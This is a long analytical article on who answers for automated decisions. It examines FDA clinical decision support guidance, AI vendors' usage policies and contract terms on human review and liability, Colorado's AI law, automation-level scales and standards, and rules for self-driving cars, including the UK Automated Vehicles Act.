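On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced the interpretation it had published in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) records complaints, including from the current chairman of the Senate health committee, that the 2022 version imposed conditions Congress had not written. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

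The most important change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it doesn't plan to enforce the device requirements. Such software legally remains a device, so the FDA could start enforcing them without a new law from Congress.

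The change makes sense medically, because a developer shouldn't have to add bad options to a list just to avoid regulation. But it may also weaken review, since a doctor who sees one option only has to agree with it instead of choosing among several.

The FDA also moved its treatment of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Urgency now counts against software because the doctor has too little time to review the recommendation. The January text still mentioned urgency under the third criterion, which the National Law Review thought might be an oversight. The FDA reissued the document on 29 January to correct such references. Few products will change category, since software for urgent decisions remains a device. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but its examples include predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours.

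### One product under two labels

That example is one of a pair in the FDA's guidance that shows how much a label can matter. In both, software takes a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for strain on the heart, and estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event. With the same inputs and type of output, the software could be sold to help doctors plan preventive care or to warn them which patients are in danger in the next 24 hours.

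| Criterion | Label A: "estimates future risk to help plan prevention" | Label B: "identifies patients at risk in the next 24 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met, since the inputs are single measurements | Met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports the professional's judgment | Not strictly met, because it gives one specific output, but the FDA does not plan to enforce | Not met, with no enforcement discretion |
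| 4. Professional can review the basis | Met, if the developer explains the inputs, method and evidence | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | The FDA leaves it alone | The FDA regulates it as a device |

Under label B, the developer must meet the FDA's device requirements. Under label A, the developer's main task is to explain the software well enough for doctors to check it. The hospital and its doctors then become the main safeguard against a wrong estimate. If the developer omits the explanation, the product fails the fourth criterion and becomes a regulated device under label A too.

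Suppose a hospital buys the product under label A and connects it to an alarm in the emergency department. The four criteria depend on the developer's intentions, so the hospital's choice does not automatically turn the developer's product into a regulated device. The criteria contain nothing like the EU's Article 25, under which a deployer that changes a product's purpose can take over the developer's duties. The answer may be different if the developer supplied the alarm as an optional setting, because that is evidence of what the developer intended.

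### Selling automation as support

Critics of purpose-based rules object that developers write the purpose themselves. A company can call its product "decision support" in the manual while its sales staff promise customers they will need fewer people to make decisions. A person is recorded as being in charge, while the deployer saves money by following the recommendations and the developer avoids the stricter rules.

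Regulators look beyond the manual to determine a product's intended purpose. In the EU, the legal definition of intended purpose includes advertising and sales statements, so a developer that promotes a high-risk use can't rely on a disclaimer. In the US, JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's labelling, claims and functionality can each bring it under FDA oversight.

If a developer splits a hiring tool into modules that each look procedural, the European Commission would still assess them as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer's background-checking tool is high-risk even though human review is officially part of the process, because the tool labels applicants "high risk" and the employer may drop them before a caseworker opens their files.

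In the EU, a developer gains little by calling a hiring or credit tool "support", because the high-risk list already covers tools that only influence a decision. Developers there are more tempted to use the words "organises" and "prepares". A searchable database of CVs is exempt, but one that puts the best matches first is arguably ranking candidates, and a regulator might not notice the difference without testing the software. In the US, the word "support" helps a developer much more, because it is close to the wording of the third criterion.

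A developer may avoid new duties when customers use its product for something other than its stated purpose. Under the AI Act, a provider has to classify its system before marketing it, but if a customer later repurposes the system, Article 25 puts the new duties on the customer. In the US, under a 2021 FDA rule, the agency will not infer a new intended use for an authorised device solely from the company's knowledge that doctors use it for that purpose. Customers' actual use can still support a case against the developer, especially if the developer trained them in that use or built the feature they rely on. To make that case, a regulator needs to see the sales presentations, default settings and usage records, which developers do not routinely publish.

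## What vendors' policies and contracts say about who decides and who pays

Developers also state what a product is for in its usage policy, which lists the uses it prohibits or allows only under certain conditions. Customers accept the policy along with a contract that settles who pays if something goes wrong. These documents bind customers even where no law regulates automated decisions. They also apply to a lot of business software, because many vendors build on AI models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

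If the lender's scoring software is one of those products, the lender has a contract with the software vendor, and the vendor has one with the company that supplies the model. The refused applicant is not a party to either contract.

### Which decisions need a person

The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed rules of the four. It requires human review of "High-risk AI Recommendations" in eleven areas, including credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. The credit rule covers approving or refusing a loan, setting its rate or limit, and producing a credit score for such decisions. The employment rule covers screening and ranking candidates, setting workers' shifts and evaluating their performance.

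Anthropic requires a "qualified person" to "meaningfully review" each recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI produced the recommendation. An employee who clicks "decline" without examining the score would fail the review requirement. One who carefully checks the score against the data the software used might meet it and still miss the false match, because Anthropic does not mention checking other evidence.

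Anthropic requires no reviewer for some tasks, including internal research, summaries that are not the final recommendation, and applying a fixed formula where the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". A lender could apparently have Claude copy income figures from payslips into a formula without review, although a copying mistake could lead the lender to refuse someone a loan. Anthropic also waives review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. This waiver does not cover loan approvals or job offers, perhaps because a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it and hiring one candidate usually means rejecting others.

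OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, employment and housing. OpenAI doesn't specify who the reviewer must be, whether they need authority to change the outcome, or whether the review must happen before the action. It sets a stricter rule for tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, and these tools need "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

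Another clause in the same policy bans evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour or personal traits, including "profiling", and has no exception for human review. Read literally, it could ban much credit scoring and CV screening. The separate rule on human review in credit and employment would then rarely apply, so OpenAI probably means something narrower.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars customers from automating decisions that materially harm someone's rights in high-risk areas, such as employment and finance, without "human supervision". Google does not specify who must supervise or how closely. On an ordinary reading, supervision is looser than review, since a manager can supervise 1,000 loan refusals by watching the totals, without reviewing each one. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions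 and actions when an application may have a consequential impact on, for example, someone's legal or financial position. The appropriate level of oversight presumably depends on the application.

| Company | What needs a person | Who the person must be | When the person must act | Does it cover business use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommendations in eleven areas, except some favourable ones | Someone with training or experience in the field, any licence the law requires, and authority to change the recommendation | Before anyone acts on the recommendation or gives it as advice | Yes |
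| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Not stated, except for a licensed professional in some advice tools | Not stated | Yes |
| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for products that refer to the policy |
| Microsoft | Decisions and actions by applications that may seriously affect a person | Someone who can give "appropriate" oversight | Not stated | Yes |

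A lender can follow its vendor's policy and still be making decisions that are legally automated. A British lender whose manager watches the overall refusal rate might comply with Google's policy, but under UK law its refusals would be automated because nobody took part in the individual decisions.

### How the wording has moved

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred customers from automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The 2026 version replaced "decisions" with "actions", which include "decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person. The change matters most for AI agents. An agent that files someone's benefits claim doesn't decide whether the person qualifies, but the person can lose the benefit if the agent submits the wrong form. Under the 2025 wording, a company could have argued that filing a form was not a decision. The 2026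 version also presents its list of sensitive areas as examples, whereas the 2025 list had looked complete.

In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI had already told users not to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions", with no exception for trades that a person reviewed. The 2026 policy seems to allow automated transactions if someone reviews them.

Anthropic narrowed its high-risk requirements and later widened them again. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) did not limit them to consumer products. In August 2025, its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that they applied only when a model's outputs were consumer-facing, "and not for business to business interactions". A lender that showed Claude's recommendations only to its employees could then have argued that the requirements did not apply because no consumer saw the output, even though a consumer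 was refused a loan.

The lender could not make that argument under the current policy. The policy applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and covers recommendations that a business uses "to implement a decision". It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The narrower rule had applied since 15 September 2025, so the lender could have made its argument for about fourteen months.

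Google's wording became more permissive. An earlier version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited "making automated decisions" in areas such as finance, employment and healthcare, and placed the ban in a list about misleading content. Google added the words "without human supervision" in December 2024. It told TechCrunch that supervision had always been the condition and that the new text was only clearer, according to All Global News' *Google AI in High-Risk Domains*. A customer could hardly have known this from the old policy, which did not mention human supervision.

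Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of models for building health software, still uses the older wording. If the terms are read literally, a company that builds on those models may not automate decisions about patients at all, while one that uses Google's general models for the same purpose only needs a human supervisor.

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, also an earlier text, told customers to "implement meaningful human oversight" as appropriate for the application. The word "meaningful" at least suggested that the person had to have some effect on the outcome, but the oversight appropriate for some applications might be quite light.

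Customers get little time to adapt when vendors change their rules. OpenAI announced its latest changes on 21 October, thirty days before they took effect, and Anthropic's contract also lets it change its terms on thirty days' notice. A lender may need longer than that to hire and train reviewers.

### Agents that act without asking

Microsoft and Salesforce, a business-software company, began advertising "autonomous" agents in 2024. OpenAI now offers agents called "dots", which can make purchases and communicate on a user's behalf. These agents are attractive because nobody has to approve each step. The usage policies allow this for most office work, such as booking a room or updating an address. But they require a person in lending, insurance and hiring, where much of the saving comes from removing the people who make or approve decisions.

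Companies that sell or run agents sometimes use "decision rights" to mean the things an agent may do without approval, such as refunding a customer up to $50. These are software permissions. They don't make the agent accountable, because an agent can't pay damages or answer to a regulator, and they don't show that the business using the agent was entitled to delegate the decision.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the user decides "what access, authority, and instructions" to give agents and is "responsible for actions they take". The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates these terms to 30 September 2026, less than two months before the new usage policy took effect. A lender that authorised an agent to refuse loans on its own would be responsible for the refusals under the service terms and in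 breach of the usage policy. Anthropic also makes users responsible for the actions their agents take through browsers and other connected systems.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare but limits its stated purpose. Under its general terms, OpenAI does not intend customers to use its services to diagnose or treat "any health condition". Users of the healthcare product must exercise independent judgment and not rely "primarily or solely on the output" when they make decisions about a patient. They may not use it to analyse medical images or patterns from diagnostic equipment. These conditions closely follow the FDA's criteria for software that is not regulated as a medical device.

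### Who pays for a wrong output

Suppose the lender builds its own scoring tool on a language model and pays the model's developer $120,000 a year. The model attributes other people's debts to 200 applicants. They sue, and the lender spends $1.8 million on compensation and legal costs. The lender wants to recover that money from the developer.

The lender would first look for a broken promise about accuracy. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation but does not guarantee that their content will be accurate. A wrong score alone is therefore unlikely to be a breach of contract.

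The developer would then point out that checking was the lender's job. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for evaluating outputs before using them, "including where human review is appropriate". OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) included "utilizing human review as appropriate" in this duty. By 2025, OpenAI had dropped those words but still required the customer to check outputs.

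An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, wouldn't help the lender either. Anthropic and OpenAI cover customers only against intellectual property claims, such as a novelist's claim that an output copied a book. Google Cloud's two indemnities, one for its training data and one for generated output, also concern intellectual property. The applicants' complaint is that the lender wrongly refused them, which isn't an intellectual property claim.

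Even the intellectual property cover has gaps. OpenAI lists six situations in which its indemnity for outputs does not apply, including when the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. It gives no indemnity for beta services. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes Google terms that also excluded products it had not yet fully released. IPsoft, a business-software vendor, does not cover intellectual property claims over outputs and warns customers that it has not tested or verified those outputs.

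Vendors may be more willing to cover copyright claims because those claims arise from training data the vendors chose, while harm to applicants depends on what customers do. Customers' fear of copyright suits also hindered sales.

Even if the lender could show that the developer had broken the contract or been negligent, the contract would limit what it could recover. Both companies exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and generally cap liability for other losses at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The lender could recover at most $120,000, about 7% of its loss, although OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's current agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

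If the applicants also sue Anthropic, Claude's developer, the lender must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment on claims related to the lender's use of Claude in breach of the usage policy. Skipping the qualified reviewer is such a breach, so the review requirement also affects who pays. The lender has the same duty for claims related to its inputs. An applicant's credit file is an input, so a claim that Claude misread it might qualify even if the lender had followed the policy. The lender does not have to cover Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

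OpenAI requires its customers to cover claims related to any application they build on its services, whether or not they broke a rule. Customers who break its usage restrictions also lose their protection against paying for indirect losses.

The caps apply to both sides, but neither company's cap applies to indemnities. The developer's promise to cover copyright disputes is therefore unlimited, and so is the customer's indemnity, which can cover suits by people the customer turned away. These are standard terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate better ones, but a small lender probably can't.

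These contracts only determine which company ultimately pays, and do not prevent the applicants from suing the developer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue claims directly against Workday, a vendor of hiring software. EU law also prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their product liability to injured people.

The lender's remaining protection is insurance, and insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusions would rarely affect a claim over a refused loan. Policies for professional errors are more relevant, and in 2025 Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion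 for them that would cut out claims arising from almost any use of AI. A lender with that exclusion and a capped claim against its vendor would pay nearly all of the $1.8 million itself.

### Colorado's exclusion for chatbots

Colorado's 2026 Act makes a vendor's usage policy part of a legal test. A general chatbot is not automated decision-making technology (ADMT) if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, and if an acceptable-use policy forbids people to rely on its output in such decisions.

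The main vendors' policies don't clearly meet the second condition. Anthropic lets customers use Claude to screen job candidates if a qualified person reviews the results. OpenAI and Google object only to automation without review or supervision. Allowing a use under certain conditions may not count as prohibiting it. A court might accept these policies anyway, but a vendor that wanted certainty would have to ban these uses outright and give up customers in hiring and lending. The Colorado General Assembly did not specify whose policy counts, so a shop that builds a shopping assistant on Claude could perhaps qualify by writing its own policy.

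The exclusion may matter less to model developers than it first appears, because another section of the Act requires them to give deployers documentation only for uses that they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for. An employer that pastes CVs into a chatbot whose policy forbids this has more to lose. It might claim that the chatbot is not ADMT, but the first condition refers to what "a person" intended, not only the developer, and the employer plainly intended to use the chatbot in a hiring decision. The employer would probably have to give candidates the notices that the Act requires, and it would also have breached the vendor's policy.

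### Colorado's ban on indemnities for discrimination

The Act also overrides some contracts about who pays. When a decision that ADMT materially influenced violates Colorado's discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. If a court awards a rejected candidate $500,000 and finds the developer 40% at fault and the employer 60%, the developer owes $200,000 and the employer $300,000. Under an ordinary indemnity, the employer might have had to reimburse the developer's $200,000 and so pay the full amount.

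For decisions from 1 January 2027, Colorado law voids a contract term that protects either company from damages for its own part in the discrimination. Even an employer with enough bargaining power to make the developer cover its $300,000 would lose that protection. Both companies may still insure themselves.

The ban would not help the lender in the refused-loan case unless the false matches amounted to discrimination, for example because they fell mainly on one ethnic group. It may not affect liability caps either. The Act voids terms that have "the effect of" holding a company harmless. A cap could have that effect if the candidate collected the full $500,000 from the employer and the employer then tried to recover the developer's share. But the Act doesn't create joint liability beyond what existing law permits, and it leaves other commercial terms enforceable.

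A developer can keep its indemnity if it supplied the documentation the Act requires and the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Since the Act separately frees developers from liability for such uses, the indemnity would probably be most useful for covering legal costs.

This exception could give the usage policies more force. If an employer uses Claude to reject candidates and nobody reviews the results, Anthropic could argue that it had contracted for screening with a qualified reviewer, and that screening without one was a different, unintended use. If a court agreed, the employer would bear the damages alone and might also owe Anthropic an indemnity. The employer would answer that it used Claude to screen candidates, which Anthropic allows, and that leaving out the reviewer was only a fault in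 how it did the screening. The Act does not settle which description is right.

Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* (2026) advises businesses to check their vendor contracts against the ban. The law firm also considers it critical for developers to state clearly what their systems are for.

### Control and inspection

Vendors defend these terms by arguing that only the customer controls how it uses the product. A model's developer doesn't choose the lender's cut-off score and can't know whether an employee read the file before clicking "decline". The developer may also charge a few cents to process an application for a $300,000 mortgage, and would have to charge far more if it guaranteed the result.

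Customers object that they have to answer for a system they can't inspect, and the contracts add to this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid reverse engineering, and OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing". The independent audits that OpenAI shares with customers cover security, not accuracy. OpenAI can change its services during the contract. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, customers get notice and have five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made credit scores slightly less accurate for older applicants might not trigger that right, and the lender might not notice the loss of accuracy.

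Customers can still test a model themselves. A lender can run it on old applications whose outcomes it knows, and repeat the test after each update. OpenAI expressly allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models. Such tests would show how often the model is wrong, though probably not why it gave a particular applicant a low score. It seems reasonable to hold a lender responsible for errors that a simple test would have found, but less reasonable to leave it with nearly the whole loss from a defect that only the developer could have found, as the liability caps usually do.

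Vendors also have more control than they imply. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models, can require them to explain their use, and can suspend those that break the rules. But it can't see whether a qualified person reviewed a loan refusal, and neither its policy nor OpenAI's requires customers to keep a record of the review. If no qualified person did review it, that may come to light only when the applicant sues. The breach then obliges the lender to pay for Anthropic's defence, but it gives the applicant no right to compensation under the contract.

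## How standards grade automation, and how driving law uses the grades

Vendors ask for "review", "oversight" or "supervision" in their policies but give no common measure of how much the person must do. Engineers have tried to supply one by grading automation. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) defines a "level of automation" as the degree to which a task is automated, reflecting how much a human controls and how much a computer does. These levels have little legal effect in lending and hiring, but in driving, who pays for a crash now depends partly on who had to watch the road.

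### Ten ways to share a job

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote a report for the US Navy on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Signals travel slowly through water, so a vehicle had to do some things without waiting for its operator. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer, which in shortened form are:

1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
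2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
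8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

The biggest practical change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the person is away from the desk, nothing happens at level 5, but the computer goes ahead at level 6. A lender is at level 6 if its refusals go out automatically after 24 hours unless an employee objects.

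The refused loan is at level 5 because the software proposes "decline" and the employee approves it. It would still be at level 5 if the employee spent ten minutes on the file. The scale records only whether someone has the chance to approve, so it can't distinguish real review from reflexive approval. The British and Californian tests for automated decisions depend on that distinction.

In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed grading automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This describes the loan case better. The software matched the applicant to a stranger's debts in the first stage, which was fully automated. The lender put its employee at the third stage, when those debts already looked like the applicant's own.

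Many industries now have scales of their own. ORNL, a US national laboratory, uses five levels, from a machine that assists a person to a machine that works alone. The nearest thing to a general scale for AI is in ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary from two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. It has seven levels:

- 0, no automation: the operator fully controls the system.
- 1, assistance: the system assists an operator.
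- 2, partial automation: some sub-functions run automatically, but an external agent keeps control.
- 3, conditional automation: the system performs specific tasks for sustained periods, with an external agent ready to take over.
- 4, high automation: the system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention.
- 5, full automation: the system performs its entire mission without outside intervention.
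- 6, autonomy: the system can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight.

Few products that vendors advertise as "autonomous" would reach level 6, since most pursue goals that a customer sets. The "external agent" in levels 2 and 3 doesn't have to be a person, so one piece of software could in principle back up another. The loan software could plausibly be at level 1 or level 2, depending on whether scoring counts as help for the employee or as a function the software performs alone, though the choice seems to make no legal difference.

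### Standards that ask the organisation to choose

Sheridan and Verplank's scale and ISO/IEC 22989 define who does what at each level of automation, but they don't specify which level a lender should use. Other well-known documents instruct organisations to choose the level themselves.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities and make them known. Another control covers how the organisation divides responsibilities with its suppliers, customers and other third parties. Independent auditors can certify compliance, and they would expect the lender to have named someone responsible for its scoring system. The lender could choose the head of lending, the risk manager or a product manager. It could also let the software refuse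 loans on its own if it had assessed the risks and put suitable controls in place.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework the same year. NIST wants organisations to set policies that define and differentiate people's roles in "human-AI configurations", and to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. It also wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST says these configurations range from fully manual to fully autonomous, and it does not recommend one for lending or any other use.

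Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority went further in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do before deploying it, and require a person's approval at defined checkpoints, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making payments or deleting data. It also recommends auditing whether human oversight works, partly because of automation bias. The organisation still chooses the checkpoints, so a lender might argue that refusing a loan is reversible because the applicant can apply again, although the applicant may have lost the house in the meantime.

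| Document | What it defines | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's scale | Who does what at ten levels | Which level to use |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Who does what at seven levels | Which level to use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A duty to assign roles and authorities | Who gets them, and whether a person decides |
| NIST framework | Outcomes to aim for, including documented oversight | The roles and the form of oversight |
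| Singapore's framework for agents | Kinds of action that should need approval | The exact checkpoints and approvers |

The three management frameworks can still help establish who is accountable. A lender that has followed one of them should have a document naming the person in charge. Otherwise, a court or regulator has to work out who was responsible from emails and job descriptions.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

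A company can ignore all five documents without breaking the law. Standards have legal consequences mainly through contracts, negligence cases and legislation that refers to them.

The EU uses the first method most systematically. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's request for AI standards, the law presumes that a high-risk system meets the requirements a harmonised standard covers if the system conforms to that standard and the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider can comply another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

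A standard therefore has this effect only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. By the end of July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published the first standard written for the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gave providers no presumption until the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers only quality management under Article 17, so a developer that follows it must separately show that people can oversee its system effectively. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption because the Commission has not cited it.

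The presumption concerns duties to regulators. In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a standard is only evidence of what that involves. A lender that ignored widely used guidance on reviewing scores would have to explain why. But a defendant can follow common practice and still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, the court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the industry had not generally adopted them.

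Legislators can give a standard more weight than this. Colorado's 2024 Act, now replaced, gave companies a defence if they found and fixed their own violations and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

Contracts are the simplest way. A lender can require its vendor to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout the contract. A vendor that loses the certificate has then broken the contract, even if no score was wrong. A vendor with a valid certificate can still produce bad scores, because the auditor examined its management and not the scores.

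### The European standard on human oversight

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible, but describes that oversight in general terms. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to turn that description into engineering requirements. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026) described human oversight as part of a broader standard that also covered logging and transparency. The standards bodies have since given it its own document.

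DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, divides oversight into reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It covers how quickly a person must react and what to do when real-time human intervention isn't technically feasible. It has separate requirements for letting people disregard, override or reverse an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. When a developer leaves some oversight measures to the deployer, the draft limits the risk that may remain.

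The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias. The main legal tests for human review don't require anything similar, so this clause could be the most useful part of the draft if the final version keeps it and the test is demanding. A developer would almost certainly have to give people some wrong outputs to run such a test. However, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A developer's test with attentive volunteers might reveal little about a lender's staff who each have 200 files to clear by Friday.

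Public consultation on the German edition closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Later that month the European Parliament's research service still counted the standard as unfinished, so developers cannot yet rely on a presumption that their oversight features comply.

A draft standard normally goes through public consultation, revision and a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets delayed AI standards skip the vote if the consultation goes well, in which case the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, developers may gain a legal presumption from the text before a flaw reported this autumn is fixed.

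Access is another difficulty. The draft may come to define what the law requires in practice, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for it. A complaint to the European Ombudsman about AI standards covered the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman asks the Commission to make the process more open. National members and stakeholders can all comment, as standards bodies reply to such criticism, but large companies can more easily pay staff to spend years on a committee than a group representing borrowers can.

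### Six levels of driving automation

Car makers and regulators grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. *Beyond Levels of Automation* traces the scale to levels for cars that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2012 and SAE later adapted. The current version, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels.

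| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who monitors the road? | Who takes over if the system can't cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | The driver, with the system doing one of the two | The driver | The driver |
| 2: Partial driving automation | The system | The driver | The driver |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The system | The person in the driving seat, on request |
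| 4: High driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The system | The system |
| 5: Full driving automation | The system, in all conditions a human driver could manage | The system | The system |

Level 0 includes cars that give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency, because their systems do not drive continuously. A robotaxi that carries passengers only within one city is at level 4. In 2021 SAE began calling levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and reserved "automated driving" for levels 3 to 5. Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021) attributes the change to confusion about what the levels meant.

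Unlike the general AI scales, J3016 assigns specific tasks to the person and the system. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarises level 2 for drivers as "you drive, you monitor" and level 3 as "system drives, you must be available to take over upon request".

A manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level according to how it designed the feature to be used, not how well the car drives. Two cars with equally good software can therefore have different levels if one company tells drivers to watch the road and the other doesn't. SAE presents the levels as descriptions and doesn't use them to impose requirements.

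### The handover between levels 2 and 3

Levels 2 and 3 can feel the same to the person in the driving seat, because the car steers, brakes and accelerates, and the person has nothing to do for long periods. At level 2 the person must still watch constantly, because the system may miss a hazard without giving a warning. At level 3 the person can stop watching but must respond to a request to take over.

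Level 2 drivers, like other reviewers, tend to pay less attention when the system rarely fails. Reuters reported in 2017 that Google dropped a highway driving feature after videos of tests in 2013 showed its employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. The employees knew they were testing an unfinished system.

At Level 3, a person need not pay constant attention but may suddenly have to take control. Someone who has been reading must first look up and work out what is happening. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a car that asks the person to take over and gets no response must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to reduce the risk. At 100 km/h, it travels about 280 metres in that time. In one sequence in the international edition of the scale, the person fails to take over and the car stops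 in its lane. That is safer than driving on blindly, but still risky on a motorway.

Responsibility can also change in the seconds after a level 3 car signals its user to take over. If the car crashes in that time, a court needs to know when the signal began, whether the user could perceive it and how long they had to respond. For these questions, the car's records matter more than the automation level stated in its manual.

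### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, replaces the six levels with one threshold. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally", a phrase the UK government quotes in its consultation on the Act. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A level 3 car might pass, but a level 2 car can't, however good its software, because someone has to monitor it.

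The law firm CMS explains that the government must also set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle passes the test and gets authorisation, the Act divides responsibility among new legal roles.

The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. The regulator can fine it or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. For a vehicle that needs no one on hand to take over, a licensed operator handles matters such as breakdowns and roadworthiness (UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*).

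The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while the feature drives. That person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can pursue the authorised entity, but the police can't prosecute the user-in-charge. Despite this immunity, the user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

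The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand (a request to take control) and the user-in-charge has not taken control when the allotted time runs out. The law then treats that person as responsible for the driving, even if they are still watching a film. To get authorisation, the manufacturer must make sure that users can perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare, and that the car can deal safely with someone who doesn't respond.

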